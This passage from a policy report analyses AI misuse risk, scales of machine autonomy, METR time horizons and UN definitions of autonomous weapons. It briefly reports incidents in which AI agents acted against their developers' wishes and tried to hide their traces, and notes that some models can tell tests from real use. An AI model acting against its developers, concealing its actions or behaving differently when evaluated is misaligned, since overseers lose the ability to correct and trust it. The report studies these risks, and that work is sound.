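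Suppose a gang of fraudsters deceives 20 people a month without AI. With AI it would deceive 50, but email companies respond with better filters that protect 20 of them. The marginal harm from AI is then 10 victims a month. Counting every fraud that involved AI would give 30, because it would include people the gang would have deceived anyway.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The steps are meant for judging whether open-weight models add to the risk from closed models and older technology, but they also suit AI in general. An analyst first describes the threat and who might carry it out, then the risk and the defences that exist without the models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence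 that the models add to the risk and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws. The middle column below gives their assessment, and the last column adds what has happened since.

| Step | Assessment in February 2024 | Developments by late 2026 |
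|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | The same kinds of attacker can use AI agents that search around the clock |
| Existing risk | Attackers need only one flaw and already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks | The older tools are still available |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws and layer their protections | The same defences work, but many organisations install updates slowly |
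| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open-weight models | Anthropic reported operators who found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month; Google found a system that turns software updates into attacks |
| Ease of defence | Language models can help defenders test code and notice attacks | Researchers using AI found the critical PHP flaws before attackers did |
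| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically | The balance is in doubt, because attackers can exploit a flaw before many users install the fix |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open-weight models added little risk here. The later cases suggest that AI in general now adds more, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from open-weight models. The operators in Anthropic's case used Claude, whose weights are not public. Keeping a model closed also doesn't guarantee that its developer will notice misuse, because searching code for flaws is usually legitimate work.

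Findings about one kind of misuse tell us little about another, and the same steps led to a different answer for non-consensual sexual images. Photoshop and face-swapping software had long made such images possible, and users of one Telegram bot had created more than 100,000 of them. But people can adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found a considerable marginal risk, with no easy defence.

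They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. Researchers had often disagreed because they were examining different steps.

Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. If each of five successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the model before it, every developer could report a small marginal risk, but the total increase would be 61%. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added therefore needs a baseline without AI. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

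### What SIPRI's experts thought

In the poll for its report, SIPRI asked experts to rate their concern about three kinds of AI misuse from 0 to 5. It also asked whether the latest advances in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, were "game-changing" because they introduced new threats, or whether they mainly expanded existing threats or changed their typical character. The averages here come from SIPRI's published counts.

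| Kind of misuse | Experts who gave the top rating | Average rating | Experts who called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, including surveillance, deception and persuasion | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

The differences are smaller than the top ratings suggest. Only one expert gave physical attacks a 5, but nine gave them a 4, and nobody rated any of the three below 2. When SIPRI asked what the international community's primary concern should be, political misuse received 10 votes, cyberattacks six and physical attacks five. Those 21 votes exceed the number of people who answered any other question, so some experts may have chosen more than one option.

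A panel like this can show that experts from several fields take misuse seriously, but its results can't be generalized to all experts, because SIPRI chose whom to invite and the groups are so small that one changed answer moves a percentage by seven to nine points. Cyberattacks' lead over political misuse in the last column is therefore too small to mean much.

The ratings are also a poor guide to marginal risk. An expert can be very worried about election interference and still think that AI adds little to it. The political question combined surveillance with persuasion, for which the evidence is weaker, and it is unclear which of the two the experts had in mind when they gave the fourteen top ratings. SIPRI held its discussions before the cyberattacks of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

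### Why AI experts and threat specialists disagree

In SIPRI's discussions, people's own field affected how new and severe a threat seemed to them, which SIPRI calls familiarity bias. AI experts were more impressed by what AI made possible than specialists in a particular threat were.

Cyberattacks show how both reactions can be reasonable. An AI expert might point to the hacktivist who, working alone, used Claude to break into at least 14 organisations. A security specialist might reply that lone attackers caused alarm long before language models existed. According to an article in Lawfare, the first White House cybersecurity summit followed a teenager's attack on sites including Yahoo!, Amazon and eBay.

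Much of this disagreement arises because AI experts focus on the new ability, while threat specialists focus on the existing risk and defences. An estimate of marginal risk needs all of these, and either group can be wrong about the part it knows less well. An AI expert who has never worked in a laboratory may underestimate how often experiments fail, and a threat specialist who has studied past weapons programmes may assume that the obstacles those programmes faced will last.

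Familiarity bias is a tendency, so it doesn't determine what any one person thinks. SIPRI also found that experts broadly agreed that misuse is a real risk that needs an immediate response. They differed mainly over how severe it would be.

### The Safety Report and the "normal technology" view

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives no overall judgment of how much danger AI has added. According to the report, the evidence for some harms from AI-generated media is robust, but data on how common they are remain limited. It describes manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread. The report leaves open whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more, and says it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold back biological and chemical attacks. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it does not assess armed drones.

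The Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN released in July 2026, gives a similar warning and adds that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

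According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how much risk AI has added.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society slowly, over decades, as electricity did. Better AI methods can appear suddenly, but companies still have to turn them into useful products, and people have to change how they work. Electricity's productivity benefits appeared nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings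 around it. Similarly, more people have tried AI than rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims, so the main defences have to act after the email is sent, through email filters and secure browsers. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening people's orders for materials. They also expect AI to help defenders.

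The argument about slow adoption is less convincing for attackers than for ordinary organisations. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal doesn't need approval and can profit from a tool that usually fails. Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools on underground marketplaces, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Slow adoption could make cyberattacks worse if it holds back defenders but not attackers. The argument is more reassuring about biological weapons, because mistakes have worse consequences for the attacker and the work requires a laboratory.

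One critic whom Narayanan and Kapoor answer argues that AI looks like a normal technology in its economic effects so far, but that its cyber and biological risks could justify government limits on what companies release. They respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that such intervention has serious downsides, and that governments should work on making society more resilient. Limits on releases could be the wrong remedy even if the critic is right about the size of the risk.

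### What the events of 2026 changed

The Safety Report's judgement about autonomous cyberattacks became outdated within months. Using evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In research, agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. By November 2026, Google had found an attack that it believed AI had run from start to finish. The case shows that attackers can use agents before they become reliable, though it does not show how often such systems fail.

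Other parts of the assessment have held up better. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and AI-written propaganda contributed little to the most successful influence operation that OpenAI reported in 2026.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They also acknowledge that they gave too little weight to how much faster AI advances at some tasks than at others, and that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent action without claiming to be certain.

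They still argue that AI's dangers appear gradually. Their main evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, which gave society a chance to respond. That same month, Bengio drew a more alarming conclusion from such incidents in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, calling the threat unprecedented. These incidents were not misuse, but an attacker could use the same abilities.

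Opinion on cyberattacks has converged somewhat. In November, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agreed that cyber disruption would become a way of life. This shared forecast does not measure how much of the disruption people would have caused without AI.

The normal technology view still fits influence operations fairly well. AI has made them easier to run, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. An essay about 78 election deepfakes, dated December 2024 in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, claimed in its title that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", which goes too far if it means AI makes no difference.

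Kapoor helped write the Safety Report and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, so the two assessments come from overlapping groups of people. They differ more about the future than about what has happened so far. The Safety Report considers it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor think society will most likely change slowly even if AI improves quickly.

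### What each kind of evidence tends to miss

| Evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What attackers have done with AI | Attacks that nobody detected or disclosed, and what the attackers could have done without AI |
| Controlled trials | How much AI changes people's performance compared with other tools | Newer models, determined attackers and society's defences |
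| Capability tests | What a new model can do on a set task | Whether a person could use that ability in a real attack |
| Expert judgement | How informed people weigh risks that are unsafe or impossible to test | Obstacles outside the experts' own field and events since they gave their views |

Controlled trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they measure only one part of it, uplift. For example, a trial can show that AI helps novices grow cells without showing how many people would attempt an attack or whether a DNA supplier would stop them.

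Capability tests are faster than trials but can overstate or understate what a model can do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this poor evidence that it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than professional skill. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, but they may also miss a dangerous ability, because some models can now tell a test from real use. In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor helped launch CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks closer to real work.

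Incident reports describe real attacks instead of artificial tasks. But they have no comparison group, and the published cases may not be typical.

The kind of evidence also varies by threat, which makes the threats hard to rank. Research on biological weapons relies mostly on tests and trials, and the main figures for drones come from interviews. Experiments measure persuasion well, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an influence operation can change an election. Cyberattacks may look like the clearest case partly because AI companies' servers and victims' computers keep records of them.

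## What do engineers mean by an autonomous system?

Engineers use "autonomous" for at least three properties: how little a machine depends on a person, how complicated its workings are, and how hard a task it can manage. They have built many scales to make the word precise, but these measure different things. In the strike described earlier, an operator marks a vehicle, a jammer cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the vehicle and hits it. That drone can rank at the bottom of one scale and beyond the top of another.

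### Automatic, automated and autonomous

People often distinguish "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines by their complexity, as Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). An automatic machine responds to its surroundings in a simple, fixed way, like a toaster or a landmine. An automated machine follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody could easily predict their behaviour from their code.

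The boundaries blur in practice because complexity has no natural breaks and a simple procedure can produce complicated behaviour. The drone's tracker repeats one matching operation on every frame, so its programmer could fairly call it automated, while someone watching the drone swerve after a car might call it autonomous. In an AI agent, the program around the model can be a short loop that passes the model's output to a tool and returns the result, and a programmer who reads that loop learns almost nothing about what the agent will do.

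Official definitions don't clearly separate automation from autonomy. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, counts a function as automation if a device performs it independently and a person used to perform it, so a self-driving car is automation. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within limits, "self-governing" (quoted in Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, 2015). This definition is broad enough to give a toaster a little autonomy.

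### In, on or out of the loop

A machine that works by itself repeats a cycle, which SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) divides into sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler on or off, then measures again. The drone's camera takes a picture, the tracker finds the vehicle and calculates a correction, and the motors turn the drone. "Deciding" can mean either calculating that correction or choosing whom to attack.

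Engineers describe a person's role by where the person is in relation to this cycle, or loop. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) defines these positions. If a person is in the loop, the machine does something, then stops and waits for the person to act before it continues. If a person is on the loop, the machine continues without waiting, but the person watches and can step in. A person who cannot intervene in time is out of the loop.

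A supervisor on the loop has to notice a problem, have time to react and have a working control. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 carried a safety driver, but she was looking at her phone. A person in the loop can also contribute very little. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude spent hours preparing attacks that people then approved within minutes.

The phrase "in the loop" is also incomplete unless the writer specifies which loop. During a single flight, an operator can be in the loop for choosing a target but not for steering.

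### From ten levels to four functions

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could remotely control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. They thought nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for such work, and favoured adding modest computer help to remotely controlled ones. Their ten levels describe how much help the computer could give.

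| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
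| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

Levels 2 to 4 describe advice, 5 and 6 describe permission, and 7 to 9 mostly describe reporting, so the levels are not steps along a single quantity. A real system could report everything and still give nobody a chance to stop it. Later summaries also changed the wording. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, describe Level 1 as no automation, whereas in the 1978 version a computer may still carry out what the person has decided. A drone that finishes an attack a person ordered could therefore fit Level 1 in the 1978 version but not in the slides.

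One number cannot describe a machine that does several jobs, and Sheridan later helped to fix this more basic problem. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. It rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. In air traffic control, for example, radar might collect aircraft positions and software might predict a collision with no human help, while a controller chooses which aircraft should turn and a pilot turns it. Such a system rates high on the first two functions and low on the others.

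The model helps designers decide what to automate. They are supposed to consider first how each choice would affect users, for instance by overloading them or letting their skills fade, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A drone pilot whose software finishes every flight gets less practice at finishing one by hand, and will be less prepared to take over when the software fails.

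### Adding the task and the surroundings

Neither scheme accounts for how hard the task is. A robot vacuum cleaner can run for months with almost no supervision, while a robot searching a collapsed building may need frequent help. Most engineers would still consider the search robot more advanced.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dealt with this by adding two more measures. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) rates a system on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Mission complexity includes how much planning, collaboration and situational awareness a mission requires. The vacuum cleaner would score high on human independence and low on the other two measures. Huang and Messina intended the framework for many fields, including the military, homeland security and manufacturing.

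Rating a machine this broadly takes extra work because someone has to measure it in many ways first. Anyone who wants a single level at the end also has to decide how much each axis should count, which no measurement can settle.

The car industry chose a narrower approach. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, covers only driving on roads and sorts features by how they divide the driving between the system and a person.

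| Level | Name | Division of work while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system helps with steering or speed, but not both |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system controls steering and speed while the person watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives, but the person must take over on request |
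| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives and deals with its own failures, within stated conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system does the same wherever a person could reasonably drive |

The stated conditions, which may include particular roads, speeds, weather or times of day, are called the operational design domain. A shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace and a robotaxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4, so the level is a poor guide to ability unless one also knows the domain. The level also reflects how the manufacturer intended the feature to work, not how well it drives.

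SAE International excludes even sophisticated systems if they only warn the driver, because they do none of the driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the version of the standard that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization, lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term. One reason is that people came to use the word for any automated vehicle, which obscures whether the vehicle relies on outside help.

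### The case against single scales

In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels made designers concentrate on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operators would share the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the board also thought the armed forces were using too little autonomous technology.

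The division of work between people and the machine also changes during a mission. A surveillance drone might take off and cruise by itself, need close direction while it searches a town, and then fly home alone, so no single level of autonomy would be right for the whole flight. The board proposed that designers consider which decisions to delegate at each rank from pilot to commander, how the division of work shifts during the mission, and what they give up for each gain.

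The board also insisted that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that software limits what the system may do. This is a fair description of how such systems are meant to work, but an operator who loses contact with a drone 500 metres from its target can no longer supervise it.

Scharre and Horowitz make the objection more precise by separating the person's role, the machine's complexity and the type of decision or task being automated. Each can change while the others stay the same. A toaster and a landmine are both simple machines that, once set, act without waiting for anyone. Their tasks differ, which is why landmines need a treaty. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, makes the same case and argues that the search for a single set of levels is futile.

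Levels are still used despite these objections, probably because a legislator or a buyer can write "Level 4" into a law or a contract. SAE's levels work better than most because every car does roughly the same job. Military robots do more varied jobs, and the jobs of AI agents vary even more.

### Levels for AI agents

The same AI agent may book a flight and search a company's code for flaws. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes what the user no longer has to do. Anthropic focuses instead on what controls the program, describing a model that directs its own process and use of tools.

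*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much of their operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks tools and determines whether the program continues, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. With each level up, users provide less input and developers write less of the code.

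*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role instead, and illustrates each level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At Level 1, the user is an operator who runs the research and gives the agent particular tasks, such as finding a statistic. At Level 2, the user and agent are collaborators who divide the work. At Level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences, such as which industries to cover. At Level 4, the user only approves certain steps, such as paying for a database. At Level 5, the user observes and can do little more than switch the agent off.

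The two scales can rate the same product differently. A programming agent that writes and runs its own code belongs at the top of the first scale, but it cannot be above Level 4 on the second if it has to ask permission before running each command. The user can often remove that requirement with one setting, without changing the model.

Lassiter and Bent organise existing tests under five properties rather than levels: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy (the capacity to operate without outside guidance), goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Separating autonomy from the other properties is sensible, because many of the tests measure skill. One navigation score, for instance, is zero for a failed trip and, for a successful one, the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. A robot that takes a 20-metre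 route when the shortest is 10 metres scores 0.5, whether or not a technician supervised every step, ready to switch it off.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI agents also measures skill, although people often mistake it for a measure of independence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

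To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating success to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

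The horizon has grown quickly. METR puts it at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that much too conservative.

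But the recent estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of them were long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few for a precise estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

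METR has since extended the test in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving at work that a computer can check. They did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

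In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an independent reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another independent analysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% with every alternative method tried. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

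It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which goes beyond what METR measured. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

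### Why capability and autonomy differ

METR says its time horizon is not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour. An agent can also run for days on short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Anthropic's September report describes attackers who had agents searching for software flaws around the clock. They did not necessarily need a model with a 24-hour horizon, since they could divide the search into many small jobs.

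A system's capability is what it can do, while its autonomy, in the sense that matters for control, is how much it does without a person being able or required to intervene. Because the two are distinct, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can take a model that can complete 12-hour programming tasks and require it to stop for approval after every command. A landmine, by contrast, has almost no capability but operates without supervision.

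Autonomy and capability are still related. People give more freedom to systems they trust, and a weak agent left alone soon gets stuck. How much reliability someone requires depends on the consequences of failure, and an attacker who tries the same method on a thousand computers can succeed even if most attempts fail. So a hostile user may run an agent with much less supervision than its developer would think wise, and capability tests cannot predict that choice.

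### One drone on every scale

The table applies each scheme to the composite drone strike. Most of these schemes were designed for other machines, so several ratings are approximate.

| Scheme | While the link works | After the jammer cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| In, on or out of the loop | In the loop until the operator marks the vehicle, then on it | Out of the loop |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 1 or 2 for choosing the target; about Level 6 for steering | Still Level 1 for the attack as a whole, because the computer carries out a person's decision; above Level 7 for steering, because no report gets through |
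| Parasuraman and colleagues | Manual choice of target; partly automatic sensing and analysis; mostly automatic steering | Same manual choice; everything else fully automatic |
| ALFUS | Some human independence; simple mission | Complete human independence; same simple mission in harder surroundings |
| J3016, by analogy | Level 2, since the system steers and a person watches | Not Level 3, since nobody can take over; Level 4 only if the drone can abort safely by itself |
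| Scharre and Horowitz | Supervised; moderately complex; steers to a target that a person chose | Unsupervised; otherwise the same |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Low, because developers wrote the procedure | Low |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 1, rising to about Level 5 after the handover | Beyond Level 5, which leaves the user a way to stop the agent |
| Lassiter and Bent | Pursues a fixed goal; limited autonomy; no need to learn | More autonomy; otherwise the same |
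| Time horizon | Seconds | Seconds |

METR's time horizon gives the oddest result, because even a perfect record would show only that the drone can do the last 18 seconds of a pilot's work. METR doesn't test flying, but the comparison shows that its measure has little to do with control. Opus 4.6 has a horizon thousands of times as long, yet a user can make it wait for permission before every step.

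The jammer changes the drone's rating under every scheme that considers the person's role, even though the software stays the same. Autonomy in this sense depends on the situation as much as on the machine, and the enemy can increase it by turning on a jammer. A manufacturer who calls the drone "operator-controlled" and a critic who calls it "fully autonomous" may both be right, at different points in the same flight.

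A label based only on the person's role also misses whether a person or software chose the target. If this drone and Russia's V2U, which Ukraine says selects its own targets, both lost their links, both operators would be out of the loop. But a person would already have chosen this drone's target vehicle, while software would choose the V2U's target. Scharre and Horowitz's third dimension, the task being automated, captures that difference, but the time horizon and the three loop positions do not.

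## What makes a weapon autonomous?

Most official definitions share the idea that a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, calls this the predominant view. States still disagree about whether the weapon must be able to kill, how much a person may decide in advance, and which parts of a network belong to the weapon. Depending on how they settle these points, new rules might apply to guns that navies have used for decades or only to weapons that nobody has built.

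### The critical functions

Drones and missiles do many things by themselves, such as balancing and navigating, but lawyers and diplomats concentrate on two "critical functions", selecting a target (deciding which particular object to attack) and engaging it (using force against it). *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* counts a weapon as autonomous only if it performs both without an operator. A drone that flies home after losing its signal performs neither function, and a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose performs only the engaging.

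The UN talks add a third function, identifying. Suppose a drone's camera shows three vehicles. The software identifies one as a tank, selects it over the others and engages it by diving into it. If the software strikes the first object that looks like a tank, identifying and selecting are the same step.

A machine usually selects a target by comparing its sensor readings with a stored pattern. *Target profiles* (2020), by the organisation Article 36, calls this pattern a target profile and proposes it as part of a definition. A landmine's profile may be a weight, and an anti-radar weapon's may be a type of radio signal. Whoever sets the profile knows what kind of thing the weapon will attack, but not which one. Much of the drafting in Geneva was about how to distinguish choosing a profile from choosing a target.

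### Five definitions

According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, notes that this definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, an arrangement engineers describe as having a person "on the loop".

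The Pentagon's January 2023 revision of the directive changed "human operator" to "operator", but Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Their software may still track the target, time the shot and steer the weapon to it. The directive applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force (CNAS, 2023), but not to mines.

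The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, defined an autonomous weapon in a 2021 position as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but something in its surroundings triggers the strike, so the user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

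China's definition is much narrower. A position paper it submitted to the expert group in 2018 listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the circumstances, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it proposed banning. An old-fashioned landmine arguably has every feature except the ability to learn. A commander would probably have little reason to want a weapon with all five.

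British military doctrine from 2011 and 2017 was stricter in another way, requiring a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction" to count as autonomous. No weapon could do this, so Britain could truthfully say it had no plans for autonomous weapons while its warships carried guns that fire automatically. Britain has since joined the consensus on the UN text, which does not require such understanding.

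Italy's definition is close to the American one but names all three functions, as its delegation explained on 31 August 2026. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the expert group's last session.

| Definition | What the machine does by itself | Must it be lethal? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
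| US directive | Selects and engages targets | No | Leaves out mines; a supervisor may be able to override it |
| ICRC | Selects and applies force to targets | No | The user does not choose the specific target |
| Italy | Identifies, selects and engages targets | Yes | People do not determine the specific target |
| China, 2018 | Carries out the whole task | Yes | Unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond expectations |
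| United Kingdom, 2017 | Understands a general aim and decides how to achieve it | No | Human oversight may still be present |

### What changed in paragraph 25

The UN text is paragraph 25 of the expert group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which 128 countries agreed to in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates call it a "working characterization" because it has no legal force and a later treaty could change it. The table compares it with the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It takes the adopted opening from EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and bases the sub-paragraphs on what delegates and the Chair read out or described during the final week.

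| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| Test | The system "can" perform the functions | The system "is capable of" performing them |
| Functions | Identify, select and engage a target | The same |
| Lethality | No condition beyond the word "lethal" in the name | Engagement "in a way that results in loss of life" |
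| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| (a) Decisions in advance | A system stays inside if an operator sets the target's parameters | It stays inside if people determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but falls outside if they determine the specific target or group |
| (b) Non-lethal use | A lethal system stays inside even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects | The same in substance |
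| (c) Future changes | States may modify the text or exclude types of system | Future understandings remain open |

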